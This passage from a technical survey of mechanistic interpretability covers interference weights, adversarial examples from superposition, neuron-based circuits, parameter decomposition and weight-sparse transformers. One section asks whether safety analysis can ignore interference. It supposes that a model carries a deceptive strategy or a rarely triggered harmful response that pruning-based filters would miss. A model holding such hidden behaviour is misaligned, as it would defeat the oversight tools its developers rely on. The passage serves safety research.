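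The one-layer model was small enough for the researchers to measure effectiveness for every weight, but they had enough compute to measure helpfulness only for samples and selected examples. Neither measure scales well to frontier models, so they suggest developing substitutes that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, whose values were similar to effectiveness in their tests.

Other researchers try to avoid the problem by changing the model or its dictionary during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In a post of the same title, leogao (2025) describes the resulting circuits as global rather than dependent on a particular input. But Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such circuits were small and interpretable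 but could be unfaithful to the model's computation. Another approach is to train cross-layer transcoders so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, and a third is to decompose the model's parameters into new units.

### Whether safety research can ignore interference

If interference weights rarely affect what a model does, people who study its behaviour might be able to ignore them. Olah and colleagues think this is quite likely true for alignment, which concerns what a model has learned to do. On this view, a deceptive strategy or a harmful goal would depend on connections that training strengthened because they were useful, and the accidental connections would be noise. In the one-layer model, the weights with the largest effects were helpful, which fits this view.

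But Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced, and say the idea needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that a global analysis of large models may be possible only if one can ignore interference.

The main reason for doubt is that someone may choose inputs on which interference matters. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same target. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.2 with the target, and the attacker activates each by 0.1, each adds only 0.02 but together they add 1, which may be enough to switch the target on.

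Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy models with the same dimensions as those of Olah and colleagues. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. Training networks to resist attacks reduced superposition and left them with about half the average interference of ordinary networks. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged. Networks whose features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest.

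The evidence from a realistic network is weaker. In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the network's activity. The reconstructions were better for more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (ICML 2026) also argues that interference can make networks vulnerable.

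Reducing interference may also reduce the number of features a network represents. Elimadi (2026) repeated the toy experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* and found that networks trained to resist attacks represent fewer features. In one version, 70 of the 100 features were weak by design, and the robust networks dropped exactly those 70. The weak features were one-thirtieth as strong as the others, so this is an easy case that may not reflect what determines which features larger networks represent.

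Whether researchers can ignore interference depends partly on whether the danger comes from the model's ordinary behaviour or from someone attacking it. A graph that filters out interference could omit the connections that matter most in an attack. Olah and colleagues want to separate interference from the other weights so that researchers can add it back when it is relevant.

Even without an attacker, a connection with low average effectiveness is not necessarily accidental. Suppose training has given a model a harmful response to a phrase that appears once in a billion tokens. The connection behind this response would have almost no effect on average, so a filter based on ordinary text could remove it along with "utions". Removing it would also hardly change the loss, so a small increase in loss after pruning is weak evidence that the remaining weights include everything relevant to safety.

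## Neurons and parameter components as other units

Turner and colleagues suspected that the connections in their one-layer model looked dense because they were using the wrong features. The same doubt applies to attribution graphs, because their features come from a separate training run, and another run might have divided up the model's activity differently. Some researchers therefore use units that belong to the model itself, either its neurons or pieces of its weights.

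### Why dictionary features may be the wrong units

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature that promotes the word "during", while a larger one might have separate features for "during" in history books, medical articles and sports reports. Training favours the split because each narrow feature fits its own kind of text more closely, and still only one is active at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the extreme case, in which a transcoder could have one feature for every training example and would have memorised the data without finding any general pattern.

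The same paper, by researchers at Goodfire, tested for feature splitting in a small language model. Transcoders with 32,000 features used more features than those with 4,000, and a follow-up check confirmed that the extra features came from splitting rather than from discovering new ones.

Feature splitting makes graphs of different prompts harder to compare. If the model promotes "during" in the same way on two prompts, but a different narrow feature is active on each, a reader might conclude that the model uses two mechanisms. Researchers can merge such features into a supernode, but only if they notice that the features belong together.

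Dictionaries also depend on the random seed, so Li had to translate graphs from one SAE to another before comparing them. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activity equally well with equally few features, the training loss gives no reason to prefer either. Neurons don't have this problem, since everyone who studies a given model finds the same ones.

### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than features to explain subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which once looked like strong evidence against using neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attribute such gaps to two choices in how earlier work treated neurons.

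The first choice concerns what counts as a neuron. An MLP layer computes a list of hidden activations $h$, then multiplies it by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream:

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Earlier comparisons used the entries of $m$ rather than those of $h$. The nonlinearity acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which can lead training to assign roles to individual entries, but this doesn't apply to the entries of $m$. They also ranked the neurons with integrated gradients instead of relevance patching (RelP).

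Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of prompts per task to rank the units and 40 others to test the circuits. Switching from $m$ to $h$ made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, roughly matching the SAE circuits. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked them without contrasting prompts, which is closer to the usual situation when explaining a single output.

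A graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes for the MLPs, because the neurons account for the whole of each MLP's output. Its edges are less exact than those between transcoder features, however. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron multiplies two signals:

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. An earlier neuron can change both factors, so its contribution is no longer its activation times a fixed weight. RelP splits the credit equally between the factors by convention.

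The circuits are also less sparse in their edges than in their nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve 80% of the behaviour, which is too many for anyone to read without further grouping.

For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers picked out 23 with informative labels and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They already knew those groups and left out more than 200 neurons, so the match is weak evidence. The interventions are more convincing, since changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, weakening or strengthening a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model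 name the state instead of its capital.

These are local circuits if they come from one prompt and task circuits if they come from many. The weights between neurons are fixed, so a global analysis is possible in principle, but interference would affect it just as it affects an analysis based on transcoder features.

### The earlier comparison with transcoders

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders performed better than neurons. Their neuron baseline kept only the neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious test would have been to trace neurons with the same gradient-based algorithm.

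A very active neuron may contribute little to the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 to the logit, and another has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3. The first contributes 1 to the logit and the second contributes 6. An activation threshold of 5 would keep the first neuron and discard the second, while a ranking by contribution would put the second first.

The two results do not contradict each other, because the 2025 comparison measured how good a description the most active neurons give, while the later study measured how few neurons can sustain a particular behaviour. The later study also used SAEs, not transcoders, in its main tests. Settling the question would require tracing both kinds of unit on the same prompts with the same method, then comparing the sizes of the graphs and how well people can label them.

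### How many roles a neuron has

A small circuit is only useful if people can tell what its neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

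In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Models have changed since then, but so have the tools and the standards. Two important choices are how much weight to give weak activations and what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might call the neuron polysemantic, while the essay treats it as one concept that grew. The 90% figure therefore depends partly on a judgement about what counts as interpretable, as the essay acknowledges.

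The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), defines a neuron's role by its place in circuits instead of by the texts that activate it. For each neuron they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then clustered these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

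They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
- Text written from the description could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

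The first test is easy to pass. For example, a rough description of a neuron for Colorado is enough, because random text is rarely about Colorado. The second test is harder because it depends on how strongly the neuron is active at each token, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its values.

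*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published on 23 November, examines what neurons output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases.

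They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of text, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the 90% in Cammarata's essay. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into concepts. The J-lens averages the model's derivatives over many token positions, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of these positions are very noisy and corrupt the average.

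Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts remained harder to locate. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons can therefore be useful without further training, but these tasks don't test whether a graph made of neurons is correct.

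### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The result covers neurons in the chosen experts but not those in one shared expert that is always on.

A little-known group called inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models and counted the neurons that each had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

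| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, in the model Goodfire tested once the shared expert is included. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens.

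These counts are far higher than the 200 or so neurons that were enough for subject-verb agreement because the tests preserve different things. The higher counts come from preserving nearly the whole prediction at every token of ordinary text. The agreement test preserves only the difference between two logits, with all other neurons held at their averages. A graph of one output can therefore be small enough to read even if the model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to write well. But the growing counts suggest that a complete account of a large model in terms of neurons would be very long.

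Another argument for using neurons as units is theoretical. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which has to hold many features in few dimensions, but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The essay also cites *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Linsefors co-wrote. That paper split a small model's weights into components and found fewer components in the MLPs than neurons.

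### Splitting the weights into components

The method behind this count is *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), published in May 2026. VPD divides a layer's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights, whereas transcoders use a new function to approximate what the layer does.

1. **Divide each matrix.** VPD writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, plus a remainder $\Delta$:

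$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent, or component for short, reads one direction $V_c$ from its input and writes one direction $U_c$. If the input has an inner product of 2 with $V_c$, the component adds $2U_c$ to the output. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the components can represent features in superposition.

2. **Estimate what each token needs.** A separate neural network gives every component a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means that removing the component should make no difference to the output, and 1 means that it has to stay.

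3. **Switch the rest off in many combinations.** Each component gets a strength $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. The model then runs with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta$$

   where $m_\Delta$ can take any value from 0 to 1. Training penalises any change in the output.

4. **Search for harmful combinations.** Some strengths are random. Others come from an optimiser that looks for the values that damage the output most, which is the "adversarial" part.

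5. **Keep the explanation short.** Further penalties push the importances towards 0 and discourage components that are important on many tokens.

The third step is stricter than removing all the unimportant components together. Suppose two components add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

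The same requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a layer should add 1 in some direction, and the decomposition uses three copies of the component that does this, one for each kind of text. The layer adds the right amount when only the appropriate copy is on. But the decomposition treats the other two as unimportant for that text, so VPD can switch them on as well, and the layer then adds 3. To test this, the researchers trained decompositions with between half and four times as many components as their main one. The number of components that VPD used stayed about the same.

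They applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 components available, 9,972 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, so even with the attention components included, there are fewer components than neurons. This supports Linsefors's argument only if the decomposition found most of what the weights do, and its accuracy leaves room for doubt:

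| Components switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

The last column shows how far into training the original model had the same loss. With only the important components on, the model's loss matches that of the original about a tenth of the way through training. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had a similar score, but it replaced a single layer of a far larger model, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

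Some combinations of the "unimportant" components also can't be removed safely. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions were useless. The researchers argue that full robustness wouldn't be desirable, but the result shows that the components are unimportant only when the combination removed hasn't been chosen very carefully to cause harm.

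### How components interact

Whether a component counts as used depends on the definition. Causal importance asks whether the output needs it. The alternative, *subcomponent activation*, measures how strongly the input matches the direction the component reads:

$$a_c = \|U_c\|\,V_c^\top x$$

A component can have a high activation but no importance if later layers cancel its effect. Because of superposition, many components respond slightly to an input without mattering to the output.

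In attention layers, the decomposition splits the query and key matrices, and with them the rule that determines where a head attends. For head $h$,

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^h \cdot U_{K,c'}^h\big)\,V_{K,c'}^\top$$

The number in brackets is the fixed strength of the connection between a query component and a key component. On a given prompt, the pair's contribution to the attention score is this strength multiplied by how strongly the two tokens match the directions $V_{Q,c}$ and $V_{K,c'}$. If the matches are 2 and 3 and the strength is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The full calculation also depends on the distance between the tokens.

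One query component in layer 1 is active on forms of "to be", and one key component is active on words that tend to come before them, such as "there" and "it". This layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components, so 720 pairs per head cover all inputs. A person could read through all of these pairs, unlike the pairs of SAE features in QK attribution.

Most of these components have non-zero weights in all six heads, so the computation may be spread across heads, as the idea of attention superposition suggests. The researchers consider the weights only indirect evidence of this.

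The paper also builds attribution graphs with components as nodes, and uses the findings to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons. VPD can therefore provide both kinds of explanation. The components and their connections are the same on every input, and the importances show which of them matter for one output.

### Comparing components with transcoders

When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did for the same number of active units. A transcoder feature and a parameter component are not equivalent, so they counted active units in three ways, including by the total number of active parameters, and VPD did better in all three comparisons.

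Much of this advantage may come from the training objective. VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer outperformed transcoders in every comparison, but it held up better when the test differed from the training objective.

To compare interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided importances below 0.1 were ignored. VPD's clearest advantages are that it splits less and can also decompose attention, though nobody has yet shown that these advantages hold in a large model.

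### Models trained with few weights

Instead of decomposing a finished model, researchers can train one whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with this aim in November 2025. In the one trained on Python code, about 99% of the weights are zero. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), the remaining weights form compact circuits for specific behaviours, and the model keeps some of its ability to predict text. The model is therefore weaker, and its circuits explain that model rather than an existing one.

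Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether single weights have a meaning on all inputs. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might identify those places. They then removed the weight everywhere except where a program said it mattered. With $L_0$ as the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ as the loss without the weight and $L_f$ as the loss with the weight restored at the chosen places, the program's score for *recovery* is

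$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.000 originally, 2.010 without the weight and 2.001 after restoring it at the chosen places, which is a recovery of 0.9. If the program has found nearly all the places where the weight matters, restoring it everywhere else should recover little. A loss of 2.009, for example, would be a recovery of 0.1. A weight counts as interpretable if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the program selects no more than half of the text.

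| Model | Interpretable on one new sample of text | Reliably interpretable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training raised the share of reliable weights about sixfold, but roughly 90% of the sparse model's non-zero weights still failed the test. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them did.

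These descriptions are global, since they have to hold on text that wasn't used to write them. But they cover only when a weight matters, not what it does there. For instance, one weight in the sparse story model matters around words such as "called" and "shouted". To explain a single output, researchers would still have to trace the weights that matter on that prompt. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to run the same test on dense models once researchers find better units for their weights, and VPD's components would be an obvious candidate.
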